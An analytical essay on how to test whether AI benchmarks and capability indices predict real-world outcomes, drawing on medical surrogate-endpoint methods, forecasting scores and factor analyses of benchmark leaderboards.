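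If takeoff is gradual, people will have years to observe results before AI transforms society. Many of those results will be hard to interpret, however, because they will also depend on institutions. For example, if regulators approve no more drugs than before, AI might be bad at finding drugs, or it might be finding plenty that are still waiting for trials. To tell which, researchers would also need to measure something earlier in the process, such as how many candidate drugs pass laboratory tests.

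Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They say that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks, on which AI has made rapid progress. Their CRUX project gives AI agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended research. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote.

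Those rejections are direct evidence of a gap, but one set of results can't show whether it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models, which could show this. If the gap grows, success in one kind of work will become a worse guide to success in the other. A company might confirm that a coding benchmark predicts how well AI fixes its software, and still learn little about whether AI can choose a good research question.

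Slow institutions may not delay every effect equally. In her debate with Narayanan, Cotra distinguishes between when AI automates the last human job and when it first has an explosive consequence. The most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, determine when the last job is automated, but an explosive consequence could come from the least cautious users, and regulation won't slow people who ignore it. Narayanan predicts that AI will affect the outside world gradually, whatever happens inside AI companies. A national average can't settle this disagreement, because it combines the least cautious users with everyone else.

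### Models the public cannot see

People outside AI companies can only check the models they know about. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Cotra points out that companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model. A company far ahead of its rivals could use its best model only for its own research and release one slightly better than theirs, as the leading company does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*. Public scores might then look ordinary during a dangerous acceleration.

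A growing delay between building and releasing models could even hide the acceleration completely. Suppose the score of a company's best internal model on some measure doubles every 3.6 months. At the start of the year the company releases its best model immediately, but by the end of the year it is releasing models that are six months old. The public sees six months of progress over twelve months, so the score appears to double every 7.2 months, half the true pace, even if every published score is accurate.

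This would be hard without a large lead. Rivals close behind could win customers by releasing better products, and Cotra finds it plausible that uneasy staff would leak the news. But she doubts that rumours in San Francisco would persuade governments to take costly action.

Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, whether or not they release anything. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, note that the public could then follow progress more systematically, without waiting until it suits a company to announce results. But Cotra wouldn't raise an alarm based on benchmarks alone, because models keep saturating them without becoming a threat to the world. She gives more weight to evidence that the companies are making discoveries faster, which she calls "a very late but also very clear signal".

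In their debate, Cotra asked Narayanan what he would think if records from inside AI companies showed AI systems rapidly gaining broad authority, such as leading teams and moving large sums of money. He said this would be strong evidence that would substantially change his views. He also thought that access to such records would help make change continuous for everyone else. On this view, whether a takeoff is gradual enough to learn from depends partly on what companies disclose.

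### How far behind the results are

A published result is about the model people used in the study, which may no longer be the best one. If a measure doubles every $T$ months and a result takes $L$ months to arrive, the newest models score $2^{L/T}$ times as high on that measure as the tested ones.

| Delay before the result | Measure doubles every 7 months | Measure doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
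| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | about 100 times |

Seven months is the doubling time that METR originally estimated for time horizons. At that pace, a result that arrives after a year describes models about 3 times behind the newest ones, and at the faster pace it describes models about 10 times behind. A trial of models that can handle one-hour tasks might come out when the newest models can handle ten-hour tasks. (They would not necessarily be ten times as useful, since usefulness need not rise in proportion to task length.)

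An old result is still useful if researchers compare it with the score of the model that produced it. The comparison tells them how scores related to real work at that level, but they then have to assume that the relationship holds for much stronger models. Jain's experiments on SWE-bench Pro show how that assumption can fail. Access to published answers barely affected Claude Opus 4.6's score but inflated Opus 4.8's considerably, so a check on Opus 4.6 would have found almost nothing wrong.

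Delay also limits how many times people can correct a measure. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives even odds of a takeoff shorter than three years. If each check takes a year and must finish before the next begins, a takeoff that short leaves time for three at most, with models improving tenfold between checks at the faster pace. Monthly checks would allow about 36, with models improving by only about 21% between them.

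### What useful feedback looks like

AI forecasters would like the sort of feedback that car safety has. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes how companies crash test cars and get a pretty good indication of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers also try out cars where there is little traffic, so steering problems will probably show up there. The tests sometimes miss things, but the consequences are limited.

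Feedback has to arrive quickly compared with AI progress to be useful for validating a proxy for that progress. If it arrives within one doubling time, the newest models will be less than twice as far along as the tested ones. Annual statistics are far too slow for this when the doubling time is 3.6 months, although they can still show whether an older forecast was right.

Feedback also has to be relevant, meaning the outcome should involve the target itself or something very close to it. Sales can be evidence that customers find a model useful, but they can't show that it is safe or will speed up research.

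Finally, the results should be public, including failures and results from unreleased models. Cotra thinks confidential reports to a government agency would be better than nothing, but that a small staff might struggle to interpret them quickly or to convince anyone else. Researchers are also still working out which indicators matter, and she expects them to do this better in the open. Companies have reasons to resist, because publishing a fast rate of progress invites competitors to copy them and publishing a slow one discourages investors. An anonymous industry average wouldn't solve the problem, because there are so few companies that people could guess each one's figures.

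These requirements are hard to meet together. Benchmarks often fall short on relevance, economic statistics on speed, and company records on openness.

Cotra suggests looking for faster evidence where people already use AI most heavily. Researchers could measure how much more quickly a solar panel factory produces panels after adopting AI. She would also like AI companies to run controlled trials when they introduce new tools internally. A company could give a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the others and compare how much work each group finished. The company would have an early estimate of the model's effect within weeks, and could publish it while the model was still close to the frontier.

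## Methods for testing a proxy against later outcomes

Once real-world results arrive, researchers still have to judge whether a proxy predicted them. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades. They call a proxy for a late outcome a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size for survival. Their methods for testing surrogate endpoints also apply to AI proxies.

### Heart drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

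After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore hoped that drugs that suppressed irregular beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with drugs including encainide and flecainide. Researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

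The drugs improved the surrogate measure, but Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early.

Irregular beats helped to identify patients at risk, but they didn't show what would happen if doctors used these drugs to change a patient's heartbeat. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too broadly, to people with heart conditions that the trial had not covered. The result of a surrogate test, whether the surrogate passes or fails, applies to the particular kind of patient and treatment tested.

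### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a surrogate is valid on his definition if a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. A study of a multiple sclerosis drug, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, turns this into four conditions that researchers can check:

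1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome correlate.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true outcome.

The last condition does most of the work. If $Y$ is the true outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment, it requires that

$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

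Once a patient's surrogate measurement is known, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast of their outcome. A benchmark would meet this standard if two models with the same score were equally useful, however their developers had raised the score. Training on exam-like questions breaks this condition because it can raise a score without raising usefulness by the usual amount.

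The criteria are hard to apply. A small trial may find no significant remaining effect only because it has too few patients to detect one. Researchers also need to know how the treatment affected the true outcome, but the purpose of a surrogate is to avoid waiting for that information. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) concludes that Prentice's criteria remain important as concepts but haven't led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid.

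### Validation across many trials

The usual method today compares many trials. Each trial supplies one data point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the true outcome. If trials with large effects on the surrogate also have large effects on the outcome, researchers can use the surrogate to predict the result of the next trial. They summarise the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

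Buyse and colleagues describe a surrogate used in breast cancer, which is whether a patient has no detectable cancer left after drug treatment before surgery. In data from 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no detectable cancer went on to relapse or suffer similar events at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across the trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate barely predicted its effect on these later events ($R^2$ = 0.03).

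One explanation is that some patients have milder disease, which makes them more likely both to respond to drugs and to stay well. A surrogate can then identify these patients without showing which drug is better. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment to patients who still have cancer, which can erase the difference between the original treatments.

Other surrogates do work. In one type of early breast cancer, the time until a patient relapses or dies predicted effects on survival well ($R^2$ = 0.85). It takes about 6 years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die, so the surrogate could roughly halve the wait.

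But a surrogate can become less predictive after researchers have validated it. For advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease worsens once predicted treatment effects on survival almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of 0.46. To explain the drop, Buyse and colleagues point to the growing number of effective treatments that patients can receive after their disease worsens.

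*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same method to AI products, treating each change to a product as a trial. A test might rank whole models correctly, or match human grades on single answers, without predicting whether a particular change will help users. Schultzberg illustrates this with 183 experiments in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same article. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After a correction for measurement noise, differences in the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effects on clicks. The judge rated clarity rather than appeal, so this is weak evidence against AI judges in general, but it does show that a precise measure can be useless for a target it doesn't match.

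Even a fairly good proxy settles few decisions by itself. In Schultzberg's hypothetical example of a customer support AI, the true $R^2$ between test gains and real gains is 0.6. If the company accepts at most a 10% risk of being wrong about whether a change helps, it can use the test result alone to approve 14% of changes and reject 6%, but it has to try the other 80% on real customers.

### The surrogate index

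A single early measure may miss part of a treatment's effect. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start from an experiment whose late outcome nobody knows yet, and from a separate dataset that contains both the early measures and the late outcome. From the second dataset they estimate

$$\mu(s, x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x],$$

which is the average late outcome $Y$ among people with early measures $s$ and background characteristics $x$. This prediction is the surrogate index. They then compute it for everyone in the experiment, and the gap between the treated and untreated groups is their estimate of the late effect.

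Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme that researchers had followed for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the whole period by 6.4 percentage points. They set aside Riverside's later results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. Using the first six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the effect faded. With only one quarter of data, however, the index gave 1.1 points.

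The method requires a properly randomised experiment and two assumptions. *Surrogacy*, Prentice's condition, means that the early measures together account for the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome. *Comparability* means that a given set of early results leads to the same late outcome in both datasets. Nobody can test these assumptions from the two datasets alone. Athey and colleagues used the later results to check comparability and found a statistically clear violation, though with six quarters of data it was only about one percentage point of employment.

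Comparability is likely to fail when the system changes. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who runs informative adverts and finds that people who click on them often buy the product. If the advertiser switches to clickbait, clicks rise but purchases don't, so an index based on clicks predicts too many sales. Adding a second measure to the index, such as time spent on the seller's website, would reduce the error. The same thing could happen to an index that predicts a model's usefulness from its benchmark scores if developers found a new way to raise the scores.

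*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Facebook. For one group of users, the company turned off some quality rules in its ranking system, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The index has a mixed record elsewhere. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, index estimates were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. Bernard, Lee and Wang's *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (2023) compared surrogate estimates with the results of nine long-running trials in development economics and found that the estimates tended to be too low.

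A simpler method, using the short-run value of the outcome itself, is often enough. Sigerson and colleagues collected the experience of 26 experts, who agreed that this measure is often hard to beat. In 200 Netflix experiments, for instance, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But an early measure can be good enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to launch a change, and still be badly wrong about the size of the effect, which matters more to someone forecasting the pace of AI progress. In the Riverside job-training result, the early effect had the right sign but was nearly twice the lasting one. The experts also warned that short-run measures can perform poorly for new products and radical changes, both of which would be common in a takeoff.

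### A procedure for AI

Researchers rarely test AI proxies this way. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. But these cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often strong benchmark results fail to predict usefulness. To find that out, researchers need to make predictions before they know the outcomes. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

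1. *Name the outcome and the date.* "AI will transform customer service" is too vague to score. "On 31 December 2028, AI will resolve at least 40% of support tickets at these 20 companies without human help" is precise enough. If forecasters choose the outcome afterwards, they can pick one that happens to match the proxy.
2. *Freeze the proxy.* Record the version of the test, the model's settings and budget, and the weights in any index. An index that its makers revise after seeing the results is no longer a forecast.
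3. *Predict.* Write down a number or a probability, along with the formula that produced it.
4. *Make a naive forecast too.* The simplest one extends the outcome's own past trend and ignores the proxy.
5. *Score both forecasts* by the same rule when the date arrives.
6. *Repeat by domain and period.* A proxy that works for coding may fail for law, and one that worked in 2024 may have failed by 2026.

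Forecasters can get results sooner with a backtest, which runs the procedure on past data. They choose an earlier date and use only what people knew then to predict what came next. Backtests are easy to bias, because a forecaster who already knows the outcome may, even unintentionally, choose a formula that fits it. Revised data can also include information that was not available at the time. A backtest is therefore a good way to reject a proxy, but forecasts registered in advance are better evidence in its favour.

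### Strong correlation in level, weak correlation in change

The naive forecast matters because almost everything about AI has been rising. In an invented example, a company releases one model a year for six years. The proxy is a benchmark score out of 100, and the outcome is the share of support tickets that customers' AI systems resolve without human help, measured a year after each release.

| Generation | Benchmark score | Change | Tickets resolved | Change |
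|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | 10% | |
| 2 | 34 | +14 | 18% | +8 |
| 3 | 39 | +5 | 25% | +7 |
| 4 | 51 | +12 | 35% | +10 |
| 5 | 56 | +5 | 43% | +8 |
| 6 | 70 | +14 | 50% | +7 |

The 0.99 correlation between the two levels is weak evidence that the proxy is valid, because anything that rose steadily over those years, such as the price of cinema admission, would also correlate strongly with tickets resolved. Release year correlates with tickets resolved even more strongly, at 0.999.

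The correlation between the changes in benchmark score and the changes in the share of tickets resolved is only 0.22. The benchmark score rose by 5 points in generation 5 and 14 in generation 6, while the share of tickets resolved rose by 8 points and then 7. Someone who saw the small benchmark gain in generation 5 and expected the product to improve more slowly would have been wrong.

A forecast shows the same thing. Suppose an analyst fits straight lines to the first four generations and uses them to predict the last two. The analyst knows each new model's score at release but has to wait a year for the tickets.

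| Forecast based on | Generation 5 (actual 43%) | Generation 6 (actual 50%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 42.5% | 50.7% | 0.6 points |
| Benchmark score | 38.4% | 49.8% | 2.4 points |
| Both | 41.8% | 50.7% | 0.9 points |

The benchmark does worse than the calendar, and adding it to the calendar makes the forecast slightly worse.

Mixing different kinds of product or model can also make a proxy look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs two classes of product change, and within each, test gains and real gains are unrelated. One class has larger gains of both kinds, so pooling the two gives an $R^2$ of 0.81. Pooling old and new models can have the same effect when the newer models score higher on both the proxy and the outcome.

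Changes in a useful proxy can correlate weakly with changes in the outcome, because the changes can be small compared with the measurement errors. In Schultzberg's support example, noise in both measurements would make a true $R^2$ of 0.6 appear as 0.24. He recovers the true figure by estimating the noise and subtracting it. Forecasters should make the same correction before they discard a proxy.

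Testing over a steady period can also understate a proxy's value. Forecasts based only on the date are hard to beat when progress is smooth, but they can't predict when it will speed up. A proxy with a real link to the outcome might, but this can only be tested over a period in which the pace changed.

### Incremental validity and held-out data

The comparison with the calendar is a test of incremental validity. The analyst makes one forecast from release year alone and another from release year plus the proxy. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are their respective errors, the proxy's contribution is $E_0 - E_1$. In the invented example it is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3 points, so adding the proxy makes the forecast worse.

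How well a proxy appears to predict later outcomes depends on the baseline it is compared with. Release date is the minimum baseline, and model size or a general capability score is more demanding. Such baselines can be strong. In *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), release timing and scale alone explained about 46% of the variation in models' scores on economic benchmarks, while an average of other benchmarks explained 77%.

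*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* tests whether adding commonsense scores to a demanding baseline improves predictions of how 23 models perform on eight other tasks. The baseline uses model size and scores on three tests of other abilities. Adding the commonsense scores clearly and consistently improved predictions for only two tasks, one about what people falsely believe and one about whether physical events make sense. For the other six, the improvement was smaller, depended on the scoring method, or did not occur.

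These comparisons are only meaningful on held-out data, which the analyst didn't use to build the formula, because a formula with enough adjustable parts can fit any past data. Some held-out tests are much easier than others. If the analyst sets aside questions or models at random, very similar ones remain in the data used for fitting. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calls a random split of a benchmark's tasks the weakest test, because passing it is uninformative, although failing it is strong evidence against the formula. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* uses a stricter test that holds out whole model families, so the formula has to predict results for Llama models, for example, without being fitted to any of them.

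For forecasting, the most relevant way to split the data is by time. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts each new model's benchmark scores using only models released before it. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the formula was fitted to 23 earlier models. Its predictions were off by a median of 12 points when it was given one of DeepSeek-R1's scores, and 3.7 points when it was given ten. A random split would have allowed the formula to be fitted to models released after DeepSeek-R1, whose scores a real forecaster would not have.

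### Scoring probabilities

When a forecast is a single number, the error is simply the distance from the result. Forecasts of events are usually probabilities, and these need a different rule. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

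The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst uses a benchmark to give three events probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40%, and only the first two happen. The score is (0.1² + 0.3² + 0.4²)/3, or about 0.087. If a forecast based only on the date gave the same events 80%, 60% and 50%, it would score 0.15. The benchmark would then reduce the error by about 42%, although three events are far too few to rule out luck.

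The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration, since the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

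### Where these methods run out

Independent data are the scarcest resource for these tests. The invented example has only five changes, so the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.8 to 0.9, which is compatible with both a useless proxy and an excellent one. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, notes that validation across trials needs at least 10 trials. The study had only two, so its researchers split them into 28 regional groups.

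AI researchers can similarly split the results from one model generation by company, occupation or country, but if the groups all depend on the same few models, their errors will tend to be correlated. Testing ten versions of one model has the same problem. Even *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, with 23 models, treats its held-out results as descriptive because the models come from only six families.

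The outcomes are often proxies too. In Schultzberg's hypothetical example, a support AI succeeds if the customer doesn't reach a human or come back within seven days, so a customer who gives up in frustration would count as a success. A benchmark could predict that success rate perfectly and still be weak evidence of whether customers got help. Testing the benchmark against several outcomes with different flaws, such as repeat contacts, refunds and a human review of random conversations, reduces the risk that they all mislead in the same direction.

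In a gradual takeoff, the most serious limit of these methods is that the relation between a proxy and an outcome can change while people are relying on it. A benchmark might predict how much AI helps human programmers, then stop being informative once AI works without them. Past validation can't rule this out, just as the early colorectal cancer trials couldn't show how later treatments would change the surrogate's predictive value.

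Trusting a proxy can also hide a change in how well it predicts outcomes. Schultzberg notes that once a company approves product changes on a test score alone, it stops measuring how those changes affect customers. The score could then stop predicting those effects without any sign of this in the data the company still collects. He recommends continuing to run real experiments on a random sample of the changes that the test would have approved. This takes time and delays some good products, but it provides evidence about the cases that people have stopped checking.

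## What benchmark scores predict about other benchmarks

Benchmark scores are far more plentiful than data on real-world outcomes. Leaderboards publish large tables with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A researcher can hide one column, predict it from the others and check the prediction the same day. This is the easiest way to test whether a benchmark predicts anything, although the outcome it predicts is only another test score.

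### How an index puts many tests on one scale

A capability index assumes that each model has a single level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They predict the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve that psychologists use for single tests, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores go from very low to very high over a narrow range of ability.

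A computer adjusts all these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, here 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in ability and difficulty matter, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

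Two invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 2, show why the index needs tests of different difficulty.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test (difficulty 0) | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3.4 points |
| Hard test (difficulty 3) | 5.7% | 33.2% | 27.5 points |

The easy test is nearly saturated, so its scores barely reflect the difference in ability. Suppose the models of 2022 took only the easy test and the models of 2026 took only the hard one. If some models from the years between took both, their scores show how much harder the second test is, and we can use the index to compare the 2022 models with the 2026 models. Single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The index stays useful for longer because saturated tests still help to place older models, while newer tests place the newer ones.

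At the frontier, however, the index depends on the few tests that the best models have not mastered. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on those benchmarks yet. The leading models can also tie on a hard test, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation when the scores are far below the maximum. An index can't distinguish the leaders if its hardest tests have stagnated. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, tests that experts assembled seemed to keep distinguishing the leaders for longer, but asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made no noticeable difference.

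### What the index can predict

Ho and colleagues checked their index against METR's time horizons, which use a separate set of tasks. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with both measurements and used it to predict the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks typically explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. Time horizons and index scores both rise with release date, so release date alone would predict some of this variation. The result is still good evidence that combining tests gives a steadier measure than using one.

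The index can also help detect a change of pace, which is important in a gradual takeoff. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the change within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If one history in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. In the real data, the method found that progress sped up from 0.35 units a year to 0.69 around April 2024, which is a reason to look for other evidence of an acceleration.

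The estimated pace also depends on which tests go into the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even if the models stayed the same. Zhu mentions a related price index for AI services that uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (rank correlation 0.998) but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

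### Why scores rise together

A single scale works because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so two benchmarks typically agree about three times out of four on which of two models is better. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

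Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks might disagree more about models released within a few months of each other, which are the models a customer has to choose between.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how benchmark scores vary after accounting for general capability. The general capability dimension captured about half the variation in the scores. A second dimension, only borderline significant, separated models that were good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. The five models that scored highest on this second dimension were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

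The essay offers two explanations for the dominant dimension, and both would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together because developers pay to improve each of them.

If the deep explanation is right, rising scores in maths and coding are evidence that AI is also getting better at work that nobody has tested. Under the contingent explanation, they are mainly evidence of progress on what developers chose to work on.

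The evidence is mixed. Claude's uneven profile and developers' spending on specialised training data are weak evidence for the contingent world. On the other side, Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on. In August 2026, Epoch still listed the cause of the correlations as an open question. A good test would be to see whether scores on a benchmark of something unusual follow the general dimension, but outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on.

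### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some newer benchmarks imitate paid work, and their makers hope they measure something exam-style tests miss. Zhu examined this using a copy, saved on 6 July 2026, of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The data covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is a model at one effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which OpenAI built from professional work tasks, and three tests of completing work with software tools. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

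Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, and tested the first three with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores vary together. A factor counted only if it was larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. The first factor was well above its threshold (9.53 against 1.79) and the second was below (0.91 against 1.57), so by this rule the twelve benchmarks measure a single factor.

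In a version of the analysis that extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half the variation in models' scores on this factor ($R^2$ = 0.505), so a leaderboard that mixes old and new models largely ranks them by age. The factor still reflects a real difference, since newer models are in fact better.

Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point fall needed to pass, so Zhu reported a failure. The narrow miss matters less than the width of the 95% interval, which ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24 points. A general factor remains after the adjustment, but these data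 can't show precisely how much of the first factor's original share was due to release date.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors, all four economic benchmarks were most strongly related to the same one. But a hard coding test and a test of factual knowledge were more closely related to that factor than two of the economic benchmarks were, so it is doubtful that the factor represents a distinct economic skill.

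To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid each of the four economic benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. Using three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a plain average of the eleven. It also reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing the hidden benchmark's average score would give an error of about 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks.

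One test found a single factor, and the other found that several factors predict better than a single index. Both results can be right because the tests have different standards. The effect of a second ability might be too small to distinguish from noise among 96 configurations, even if including it makes predictions slightly more accurate.

The gain appeared with two linear methods, which add up weighted scores, but not with two tree-based methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no cut-offs. With the tree-based methods, the three factors did worse than the average on all four benchmarks, raising the squared error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear results are more reliable, because those methods predicted better overall and trees often predict poorly from so few examples. But even if the advantage is real, it is probably small, because it depends on the choice of method.

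Even the linear result doesn't show that economic benchmarks are special. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average. Also, when Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three stayed in the table, so the predictions could draw on very similar tests. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all four together.

For most purposes, an average of the other benchmarks is a good substitute for an economic benchmark. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time, so that the ranking doesn't mostly reflect release date.

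### Which work the tests leave out

Agreement between benchmarks is less reassuring if they all test similar things. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's database of jobs. An AI model matched a sample of the tasks to kinds of work, and human checkers agreed with its matches about 90% of the time.

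The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which by Wang and colleagues' count accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and legal work 0.3%, even though 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. The benchmarks also favoured two skills, getting information and working with computers, and mostly left out dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience.

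A general factor calculated from these benchmarks is therefore general only across the tests that researchers found practical to build. This would do little harm in Epoch AI's deep world, but in the contingent world an index could rise for years while AI made much slower progress in management or law.

Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed took at least some of their material from existing ones. Scores on two benchmarks that share questions will agree more than scores on independent ones, and any flaw in the shared questions will affect both. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy when students can't use calculators, so a model's score on a benchmark made of such questions may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

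Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, when two benchmarks give different results for a pair of models, a researcher can't easily tell whether the benchmarks measure different abilities or one of the score gaps is due to chance. The review covers papers from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

### Building tests from a list of jobs

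*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) tries to address poor coverage by starting from the work people do in their jobs. It takes O\*NET's list of 2,087 work activities, such as "Maintain medical records", and searches 4.5 million public chatbot conversations for requests that match an activity. It finds at least 50 suitable requests for 143 activities, or 7% of the list.

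For the rest, they generated requests artificially. An AI model played a worker with a particular job and employer, and an "interviewer" asked for a prompt that had cut the time the worker spent on a task by 90% to 100%. A stronger model checked whether the prompt was realistic and answerable. If the prompt failed, the interviewer asked for one that saved less time, and so on until one passed.

Wan and colleagues gave the requests to ten models, and an AI judge compared each answer with one from o3-mini. They also built tests for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval to see whether scores on them could predict GDPval scores. They estimate that the questions for these tests cost less than $1,000 to produce, while GDPval's cost more than $500,000.

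The new tests had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval, so a new test and GDPval would rank two models in the same order for an occupation roughly three times out of four. The new tests matched or beat general capability benchmarks in most comparisons, though not all results were statistically significant.

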